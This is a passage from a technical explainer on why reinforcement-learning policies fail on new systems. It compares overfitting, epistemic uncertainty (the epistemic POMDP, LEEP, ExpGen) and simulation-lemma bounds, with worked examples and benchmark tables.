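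In their model, the observation combines a part that relates to the state in the same way in every system with a part whose relation to the state changes from one system to the next. A one-dimensional version shows why this causes trouble. Let the state be a number $s$ and the best action $-s$. The policy receives two numbers, $o_1 = s$ and $o_2 = c\,s$, where $c$ is $1$ in some systems and $-1$ in others. Consider the policies

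$$a = -\big(\alpha\, o_1 + (1-\alpha)\, o_2\big)$$

In a system with $c = 1$, every value of $\alpha$ gives the best action, so the training score is the same for all of them. In a system with $c = -1$, the action becomes $-(2\alpha - 1)s$, which is right only for $\alpha = 1$. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting with both weights at zero, gives the two inputs equal weight, so $\alpha = \tfrac12$. That policy is perfect in training, but its action is always zero when $c = -1$. Adding one training system with $c = -1$ forces $\alpha$ to 1 and fixes the failure without lowering the training score, so the overfitting view is right in cases like this.

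Song and colleagues studied a version with 100 useful and 1,000 irrelevant dimensions. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, and it shrank when they made the network wider or deeper. They also tested how many levels a network could memorise when it received only the irrelevant part of its input. CoinRun's three-layer network memorised 30 levels but not 50, the deeper one memorised two but not five, and a still larger one could not memorise even two. The networks with more parameters therefore memorised fewer levels, although counting the policies they can represent would suggest they should memorise more.

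#### Memorised levels

In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) consider policies that memorise the levels themselves. They treat a training level as an "instance", a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every sequence of actions. In the game as a whole, there may or may not be a hazard just beyond the edge of the screen, but within one instance this is fixed, so a player who knows the instance could finish it without seeing the screen. With several instances, the agent only has to work out which one it is in. It may be able to tell from the background, or from a detail found in only one training level, such as two enemies before the first platform.

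Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the general rules of the game can score lower on the training levels than one that recognises each level. Maximising the training return therefore pushes the agent to recognise levels. They compare this to speed-running, in which a player who has memorised a level races through places where a newcomer would slow down in case of a hazard.

Their experiments on CoinRun fit this account. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unbounded supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on new ones. Familiarity with the 500 levels thus raised the average score on them by 0.60 points, but the agent trained only on them scored 1.58 points lower on new levels. The second agent also took 4.65 frames longer on average to finish the levels it completed among the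 500, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames. This difference varied a lot between levels, but its direction suggests that the second agent was more cautious.

The same paper gives a bound that suits neural networks better than one based on counting. If $|I|$ is the number of training levels and returns span a range of $C$, the expected gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|} \times \text{MI}}$$

where MI, the mutual information, measures how much the trained policy reveals about which levels it trained on. A huge network can have a small gap under this bound, provided that it would have come out much the same after training on a different set of levels.

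### Overfitting a single system

A policy can also overfit when there is only one system and it never changes, in which case the data points are observed transitions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that doesn't know the system's transition probabilities. The planner estimates them from $n$ samples of each state and action, then computes the best policy for the estimated model. The task has a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner may use a smaller one, $\gamma$, and so look less far ahead. This is usually done to save computation, but Jiang and colleagues show that it also limits overfitting.

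The argument is based on counting the policies the planner could choose. The states, actions and rewards are fixed, but the transition probabilities can be anything. If $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal, barring ties. As $\gamma$ rises, the set $\Pi_\gamma$ of policies that could be optimal never loses a member. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state. With ten states and two actions, the set grows from one policy to at least 256 out of 1,024.

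With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the loss compared with the best policy is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the loss from discounting future rewards too heavily, and it falls as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second has the same form as the bound for a finite set of policies. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so the best $\gamma$ should be an intermediate value that rises as data accumulate.

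The formula is too loose to use for choosing $\gamma$. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the first term alone is 97.5, and the largest possible loss is 100. The experiments are more convincing. On 1,000 random systems with ten states and two actions, the best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each. Raising $\gamma$ past the best value kept improving the policy's score in the estimated model but made the policy worse in the real system. Choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, the method of held-out groups from the curve-fitting example, came close to the best fixed choice for every amount of data.

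The same thing happened when the planner had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times before each move. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

So a tuned policy can overfit even within its own system if it learned from too little data. But the traffic controller trained on newly randomised arrivals in every run, and more runs at the same demand would not have prepared it for a different pattern. The planning-horizon result explains poor performance in the training system, but it does little to explain why a policy that is nearly optimal there fails elsewhere.

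### When more systems are not enough

A large sample of systems only helps if training can find a policy that works in all of them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, show that finding such a policy can be the main difficulty. They measure this difficulty by the number of queries needed, where a query means trying an action in some state of a system and observing the result.

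The argument starts from a classical result known as the simulation lemma. Suppose that two systems run for $H$ steps, and that at every state and action their rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ and their transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$. Then the return of any policy differs between them by at most $(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})H$. If the differences are much smaller than $1/H$, a policy tuned to one system performs almost as well on the other.

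Once the differences are of the order of $1/H$, the problem becomes very hard in the worst case. Malik and colleagues construct a family of systems with identical transitions and slightly different rewards. Each system is easy to solve on its own, and one policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. Even so, finding a policy whose average return is within a quarter of the best can take on the order of $|A|^H$ or $2^d$ queries, whichever is smaller, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With seven actions and ten steps, $|A|^H$ is about 282 million. The proof doesn't limit how many systems can be drawn, so the obstacle is not a shortage of systems. The shared policy could be any of the possible routes, and solving the systems one at a time doesn't reveal which.

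The search becomes manageable under the stronger condition that one policy is close to optimal from every state, not just from the start. If the systems also share deterministic transitions, the learner can build the policy one step at a time. At each step it tries every action in a fresh batch of systems, estimates the best return achievable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. For ten steps, seven actions, an error of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 79,000 systems per step. Malik and colleagues describe this as a toy setting, somewhat removed from practice.

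Both results assume that some policy is close to optimal in every system. That is plausible for CoinRun, where one policy solved 98% of levels. The assumption is false for the chain of shops, and for any family of systems where the best action depends on a statistic that the policy doesn't observe. In those families, training on more systems still removes the sampling error, but the best single policy remains worse than a policy that receives the system's identity as input.

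### Later evidence

The overfitting diagnosis has held up well for computer-generated games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the now-standard Procgen protocol and tests only on levels outside the 200 used for training. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes generated levels as an effective way to make agents generalise over a distribution rather than fit only the levels they have seen. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on one fixed environment kept improving there, but their test scores rose at first and then stalled or became unstable.

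In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) also assume that agents tend to overfit their training environments. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and used them to build a predictor that estimates an agent's score on unseen levels from its network weights alone. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) disputes how the gap is read, objecting to the missing "random floor".

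Researchers now also train language-model agents on more environments to narrow the gap. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The score rose fastest between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. Part of the overall gain comes from training at all, rather than from adding more environments, because the 18.4% baseline is a model without this training.

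*EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models of three sizes improved as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 to 85. It describes the returns as diminishing, though the last step added only ten environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of environment with 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The synthetic set gave better results on mathematics tests outside the training domain, but the two sets differ in source as well as variety.

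These experiments support the advice to train on more systems. They are weaker evidence about the cause of the gap, because they test models on separate benchmarks rather than on new samples from the training source. Training on a larger collection of environments may improve benchmark scores because the collection includes more of the skills the benchmarks require, even if models trained on the smaller collection did not overfit to it.

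## The view that the gap comes from not knowing which system one is in

Training a policy on more systems reduces its errors on new ones, but some errors remain as long as the number of training systems is finite. Ghosh and colleagues ask how a policy should act given that it will sometimes be wrong. Their introductory example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. A map shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can also look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo.

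In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy, even though it is worse in every training zoo.

The map of the new zoo gives the location, so nothing is hidden from the robot in the usual sense. But many rules for reading maps give the same answers on all the training maps and different answers on a new one, and the robot cannot tell from the training data which rule is right. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from missing data, not from chance. It makes a new system partly hidden from the robot even when the system's state is fully visible.

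### The epistemic POMDP

Let $D$ be what training revealed. A prior distribution $P(M)$ over possible systems, updated on $D$, gives a posterior $P(M \mid D)$ that puts its weight on the candidates consistent with training. Each candidate $M$ is a complete account of how every level or zoo behaves, including the unseen ones. The epistemic POMDP is a new decision problem built from these candidates:

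1. Each episode begins with a draw of $M$ from $P(M \mid D)$ and a starting state from $M$.
2. The policy acts in $M$, which stays fixed until the episode ends.
3. The policy receives the state $s$ but not the identity of $M$.

The full state is therefore the pair $(M, s)$, as in a contextual Markov decision process with a hidden context. Here, though, part of the state is hidden because training was limited, and enough training would reveal it.

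Return in this problem equals expected test return, provided that the prior is right. If the true system is a draw from $P(M)$, then after training has revealed $D$ its distribution is $P(M \mid D)$. The expected test return of a policy is its average return over that distribution, which is also what it earns in the epistemic POMDP:

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

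So the best policy in the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected test return. An ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, but when the process is partially observed, the best policy generally needs memory because earlier outcomes carry information about $M$. Without memory, the best policy may have to choose some of its actions at random.

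### The guessing task

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and picks one of ten labels for it. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again on the same picture. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 20 guesses.

In one experiment, a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value, was trained to name the items in 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either names the item at once or repeats the same wrong label until time runs out, because nothing in its input changes after a mistake. Two simple variants matched its training score and did better on new pictures. One guesses at random after a wrong first guess. The other tries the labels from most to least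 likely, ruling out each one that fails.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. The table gives the average number of wrong guesses. For the policies that guess at random, the averages ignore the limit of 20, which would hardly change them.

| Policy | If a shirt | If a coat | If a dress | Overall |
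|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 0 | 20 | 20 | 8.00 |
| Random, equal odds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Random, best odds | 1.12 | 1.99 | 4.18 | 1.68 |
| "Shirt", then random | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Elimination | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The "best odds" come from a short calculation. A policy without memory that picks label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct. If $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is correct, the expected number is

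$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

This is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$, which here gives probabilities of about 47%, 33% and 19%. Guessing each label with its own probability, 60%, 30% and 10%, gives exactly 2 wrong guesses on average, the same as guessing all three with equal probability.

If the agent had only one guess, the task would be ordinary classification, and the most likely label would be the best choice however unsure the agent was. Uncertainty matters here because a failed guess rules out a label and the agent gets another try.

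Better training would shrink all these penalties. With probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the average penalty would be 0.80 for always guessing "shirt" and 0.05 for elimination. Both views therefore predict that the gap closes as training systems are added. The CoinRun curves show this pattern, so they are not evidence for one view over the other. The views differ on how to improve the policy when the number of training systems is fixed. On the overfitting view, it needs to make fewer mistakes, while on the view in this section it also needs to recover from them.

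### How policies that look good can fail

Three small constructions show that the loss can be large. In the first, the true system is A with probability 99% and B with probability 1%. Staying put gives a reward of 0 in either system, while switching gives 1 in A and −199 in B. Always switching is optimal in A, so it has a 99% chance of being the best policy, but its expected reward per step is $0.99 - 1.99 = -1$, compared with −0.5 for choosing at random and 0 for staying put.

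Increasing the penalty can make always switching arbitrarily bad. But if rewards have a fixed range, the expected loss shrinks as B becomes rarer, so a policy that is best in nearly every candidate has a large expected loss only when the penalties in the exceptions are very large. Memory helps a great deal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that switches once and continues only if the reward was 1 has an expected return of about 97, compared with −100 for always switching.

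The best policy may also take actions that are wrong in every candidate. Suppose A and B are equally likely and there are two ways of switching. One gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, and the other gives the reverse. Each loses an average of 0.5 per step, so the best policy without memory is to stay put, which is optimal in neither system. Similarly, the broad stock level of 16 in the shop example was wrong for both the quiet and the busy shop. A method that only chooses between the candidates' optimal actions, or mixes them, would not find such a policy. With memory, trying one switch and watching the reward would beat staying put. But the best policy can include such actions even when it has memory, as in the zoo example, where looking through windows is worse in every zoo than reading the map correctly.

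The best policy without memory is often random, but adding randomness in training can fail to produce it. A common method is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions unpredictable. Ghosh and colleagues use a tree of left-or-right choices to show how this can fail. The goal is at the far left or the far right with equal probability, and any other end sends the agent back to the top. The best policy without memory is random only at the top, where it tosses a coin to pick a direction. It then keeps going that way, so it reaches the goal in two passes on average. A policy that always goes left never finds a goal on the right.

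Suppose the policy also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at every later choice. With 20 choices it needs about 15 passes on average, and with 50 it needs about 350. Randomness helps only where the policy is unsure, but a uniform entropy bonus encourages it everywhere. In tasks like the guessing game, an entropy bonus can produce the best memoryless policy, but only if the label probabilities happen to match the rewards in a particular way.

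Later papers draw a sharper contrast for policies with memory. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) construct tasks of $d$ steps in which a policy that uses what the evidence has ruled out always succeeds, while one that ignores this succeeds with probability at most $2^{1-d}$, or about 0.2% for ten steps.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of depth $d$ whose correct answer is equally likely to be any of $2^{d-1}$ endpoints. A fixed policy finds it with probability $1/2^{d-1}$, whereas one that backtracks and rules out wrong answers always finds it. The comparison leaves out search time, though. If only the endpoints give information, the backtracking policy must visit about half of them on average, a number that grows exponentially with depth.

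### LEEP

For games with image inputs, nobody can write down a posterior over all possible systems, so LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), the algorithm Ghosh and colleagues propose, replaces it with a handful of resampled training sets.

1. It draws training levels at random with replacement to make $n$ overlapping sets, a procedure known as bootstrapping. Each set stands in for one candidate.
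2. It trains one policy $\pi_i$ on each set using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and adds a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy $\pi$:

$$L(\pi_i) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

3. It combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

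$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has a theoretical basis, because the combined policy's return over the $n$ candidates is at least the average return of the separate policies, each on its own set, minus a term that grows the more the policies differ.

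LEEP combines policies optimistically, keeping any action that at least one of them favours. Suppose there are two actions, and three policies put 95% on left while a fourth puts 95% on right. A plain average would choose left 72.5% of the time, but LEEP chooses each action half the time. If all four put 95% on left, so does LEEP. The combined policy is therefore random where the policies disagree and nearly deterministic where they agree, as the tree example requires. It has no memory, however, so after a wrong guess it can try again but cannot rule out the options that have already failed.

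#### Tests on Procgen

The tests used four policies and four Procgen games known for large generalisation gaps, with 200 training levels each. Over 50 million steps of training, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between runs. The table gives the average test return and the variation between runs at 25 million steps, halfway through training.

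| Game | PPO | PPO with a level-identifying memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 5.25 ± 0.50 | 6.53 ± 0.12 |
| Heist | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 3.73 ± 0.45 |
| BigFish | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 2.74 ± 1.10 | 4.16 ± 0.42 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 ± 0.33 | 1.57 ± 0.30 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

At this stage, LEEP had no advantage in Dodgeball, so the gain there came only with longer training.

The middle column comes from a policy with an added memory that correctly identified its training level more than 99% of the time. It did no better than plain PPO. The training levels were already fully visible, so the memory added nothing during training and learned nothing useful for new levels. This also distinguishes the epistemic POMDP from the more familiar problem of estimating an unobserved quantity such as friction.

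When PPO was trained on only 50 Maze levels, its test return fell during training and ended below that of its random initial policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty also improved on PPO, but by less than LEEP did. Averaging the policies worked less well than the optimistic rule. Using more policies also raised the Maze score, from 5.11 with one to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight.

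#### Doubts about LEEP

An ensemble may help for reasons unrelated to acting under uncertainty. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained several new networks to copy one finished policy and averaged their outputs. The averaged policy can generalise significantly better than the original. They argue that averaging makes a policy less sensitive to irrelevant changes in its input. For example, a robot arm trained with its shoulder in four positions around a target should act the same way from positions in between. If so, part of LEEP's gain could come from making fewer errors rather than from handling them better.

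LEEP also did badly in a wider test. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared it with PPO on new levels of all 16 Procgen games after 25 million steps. LEEP scored higher in three games and lower in 13, sometimes by a wide margin. In StarPilot, it scored 3.2 and PPO scored 24.9. But LEEP scored only 5.3 even on the StarPilot training levels, compared with 29.0 for PPO, so it had mostly failed to learn the game. This is probably because LEEP splits the same amount of experience between four policies.

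The other weakness is the prior, because LEEP's candidates are resampled training levels and cannot represent a kind of level that training never included. The traffic controller is an extreme case, since resampling its single demand pattern gives four identical training sets. To represent uncertainty about demand, an engineer would have to supply other plausible patterns, and how well the policy worked would depend on which ones they chose. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation that may be hard to scale up.

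The uncertainty doesn't matter if one policy is optimal in every candidate system, because the agent can follow that policy without knowing which candidate is the true one. For example, a robot that can safely grip every object at full force doesn't need to know how slippery each one is. Solving the epistemic POMDP then gives the same policy as ordinary training.

### Exploring at test time

LEEP acts at random when it is uncertain, so it is slow to get out of a maze. Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random actions with a policy that has a memory and is trained to explore. The policy is rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited in the episode.

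This exploring policy generalises much better than one trained to reach the goal. With 200 training levels of Maze, its generalisation gap was 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for the goal-seeking policy. In Jumper, the gaps were 8.5% and 27.5%. The suggested explanation, which draws on the overfitting view, is that the exploring policy has less to memorise about each level because it ignores where the rewards are.

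Their algorithm, ExpGen, also trains ten memoryless goal-seeking policies. If enough of them agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it explores for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where they agree again. The random length prevents a loop in which exploration takes the agent one way and the goal-seeking policies send it back.

The table compares test scores on six of the games, all with 200 training levels. The IDAAC method trains a policy to ignore irrelevant features of the image.

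| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Comparing results across games probably gives the best evidence that the gap has different causes in different games. In BigFish and Plunder, learning to ignore irrelevant features helps a great deal and exploring helps little or not at all, as the overfitting view would predict. In Maze, learning to ignore features does no better than PPO, while exploring raises the success rate from 56% to 83%. The right route depends on the maze's layout, so a policy can't treat the layout as irrelevant. Training ExpGen's goal-seeking policies with IDAAC gave the best results over the whole suite, although no method did well on Dodgeball.

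In a further experiment, the agent could not see the walls or the goal, so its observations contained no irrelevant details to fit. An agent with memory still reached 85% success on 128 training mazes, but on new ones it did about as well as a random policy. It could presumably work out from its own movements which training maze it was in and then follow the memorised route. An agent can thus also overfit through its memory when that memory is trained only for reward.

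Exploring at test time is dangerous when a wrong action can be disastrous. Zisselman and colleagues suggest also training an ensemble to estimate how bad each action is, so that the agent can avoid actions the ensemble rates as unsafe, but they did not test this.

#### Later work

The same idea works for imitation. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people demonstrate tasks with part of the view hidden, which forced them to explore. The policy trained on these demonstrations received the full view. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to insert pegs of two shapes into matching holes and then tried two new shapes. It succeeded 20% and 17% of the time after ordinary demonstrations, and 100% and 96% of the time after demonstrations in which the shape of the hole was masked.

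Exploratory demonstrations are longer, so they also give the policy more data. To check whether this explained the result, the team trained a Maze policy on 4,600 ordinary demonstrations, enough to match the number of steps in 2,000 blindfolded ones, and it still overfitted. Hiding too much from the demonstrator did not help either. When heavy visual noise cut the human success rate to 58%, the robot's success on the new shapes fell to 21% and 54%.

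*Beyond Markovian* applies the argument to language models that solve problems step by step. In a toy task, the model earned a reward for repeating a symbol from its prompt exactly three times, and the test used different symbols. Under standard training the model memorised the training answers, whereas training over several hypotheses taught it to switch strategy when one failed. On mathematics problems, models trained with this method were more accurate than those given standard training and used up to 50% fewer tokens, but accuracy did not depend strongly on how often a model reconsidered its approach. The information gained from each attempt seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts.

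Nath and colleagues trained a small language model to find a secret number by asking questions, rewarding each question for the share of remaining candidates it eliminated. The model matched much larger ones and learned faster than one rewarded only for the whole episode. This supports training agents to act on what they have ruled out, but the secret number is hidden by design, so the result is not evidence that limited training leaves anything hidden in a fully visible task.

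*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) uses an expert with access to the hidden state. In a maze where the learner sees only its surroundings, the learner acts up to some point, and then the expert, which knows the true position, takes over. The learner then trains to choose the expert's actions using only its own history.

Exploring can mean giving up some reward, even when it is safe. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of records, where the usual advice is to avoid actions the records don't cover. Its simplest example has two slot machines, one that pays out half the time in the records and one that the records don't cover. A cautious agent always plays the known machine, while an agent trained on the epistemic POMDP briefly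 tries the unknown one and then settles on whichever looks better.

Suppose that the unknown machine pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, and that ten plays are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, the cautious agent wins 50 times on average. The exploring agent wins an average of 47 times if the unknown machine is bad and 80 times if it is good. The exploring agent therefore wins more on average if the chance that the machine is good exceeds about 9%.

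Ni and colleagues tested a full version on 33 sets of records, mostly of simulated robots. Overall, it did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new best scores on seven of the sets. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or when it was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of actions. When the records already contain near-optimal behaviour, there is little left to find by exploring, and exploring still gives up some reward.

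## The view that a tuned policy is right for its own system

On the third view, nothing has gone wrong when level 9, the best stock level for the quiet shop, does badly in the busy one. The goal was to find the best policy for one system, and level 9 is that policy. On the other two views, the training system is evidence about systems where the policy will be used later. If the shop stays quiet, there are no later systems, and the cost of level 9 under busy demand is irrelevant. If demand changes, the failure comes from distribution shift and doesn't show that the shop drew the wrong conclusion from its data.

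A defender of this view would also say that when the system changes, identifying the new one and tuning to it is better than hedging. In the stock example, when busy demand was unlikely, knowing the system was worth far more than the best hedge. Walton and Xu (2021), in *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues*, describe a similar approach to queues. Where the usual assumptions hold, an engineer can estimate the arrival rates from data, put them into a formula for queue length, and choose the capacity that gives the best result, without training a policy on a range of arrival rates.

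But some goals can be met without knowing the arrival rates. MaxWeight is a scheduling rule for networks that can serve only certain combinations of queues at once, and it favours the combinations with the longest queues. As Walton and Xu explain, if any policy can keep the queues from growing without limit, MaxWeight can too, whatever the arrival rates. Keeping queues from growing without limit is a weaker goal than minimising waits, so a policy tuned to the true rates may still give shorter waits. Walton and Xu also point out that a rough forecast of arrivals over the next two minutes may be more useful than a very accurate daily average.

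Nobody knows a system exactly, and few systems stay exactly the same. The case for tuning therefore depends on how much performance a tuned policy loses when the real system differs slightly from the assumed one.

### The simulation lemma

The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which appeared earlier in a version for a fixed number of steps. The discounted version compares two systems, $M$ and $\hat M$, with the same states, actions and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every state and action the transition probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in L1 distance:

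$$\sum_{s'} \big|T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

This distance runs from 0 to 2, and a value of 0.02 means that 1% of the probability has moved to different next states.

The proof begins with a single policy that runs in both systems. Let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be its expected returns from state $s$, and write $T(s')$ for the probability of moving to $s'$ under the policy's action. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

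$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s')\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s') - \hat T(s')\big]\hat V(s')$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ at any state. The first sum is at most $\Delta$. In the second, at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability moves, and since returns lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the move changes the average by at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Therefore

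$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The loss of a tuned policy is at most twice this, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in $\hat M$ and $\pi^*$ the best in $M$. Moving $\pi^*$ from $M$ to $\hat M$ costs it at most the amount above. In $\hat M$, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$. Moving $\hat\pi$ back to $M$ costs at most the same amount again. Hence

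$$J_M(\pi^*) - J_M(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the tuned policy loses at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198, which is uninformative because the highest possible return is only 100.

#### What a long horizon does

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of this horizon. One factor of the horizon arises because the systems can diverge at every step, and the other because each divergence can leave the policy in a worse state for the rest of the horizon. Errors in the reward matter less because they don't change which states the policy reaches. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.02 lowers the tuned policy's return by at most 4 out of 100.

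Part of the problem is a loose proof. The usual argument lets the two systems drift apart by another $\varepsilon$ at each step, so with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ they could have nothing in common after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr show that the distributions over states still overlap by at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ after $t$ steps, which is 37% after 100. This gives a bound on the difference in one policy's return that no proof can improve:

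$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 49.7, about half the original 99. Doubling it to cover the tuned policy gives 99.5 out of a possible 100, which is hardly more informative than the 198 obtained by doubling the original.

A policy tuned to one system can earn far less than the best policy on a very similar system. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and the policy can run it on setting A or setting B. In the training system, A breaks the machine with a probability of 1% per step and B with a probability just under 1%, so the tuned policy chooses B. In the real system, A never breaks the machine and B breaks it with a probability just under 2%. Each setting's break probability differs by only about 0.01 between the systems, or 0.02 if the matching change in the probability of not breaking is also counted.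 With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the tuned policy earns about 8.5 in the real system, while choosing A would earn 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it earns about 34, while choosing A would earn 100.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that improvements must come from training the simulator differently, since a better proof won't help.

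The lemma is a worst-case result, though. It uses the largest difference at any state, even one the policy never visits, and it assumes that the policy never recovers from a bad transition. In many real systems it can recover. For example, an unusually long queue at a traffic light may clear within a few cycles. When the differences are large, the lemma gives no useful guarantee. The quiet and busy demand distributions are a distance of 1 apart, so the lemma gives no reason to expect level 9 to work in both.

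### Acting on an estimated model

Stronger results exist for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory. The state $x_t$ and the control input $u_t$ are vectors, $w_t$ is random noise, and the controller minimises the long-run average cost:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for deviations and control effort, respectively. If the controller observes $x_t$ exactly, the problem is called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), and the best policy is $u_t = Kx_t$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix called the gain.

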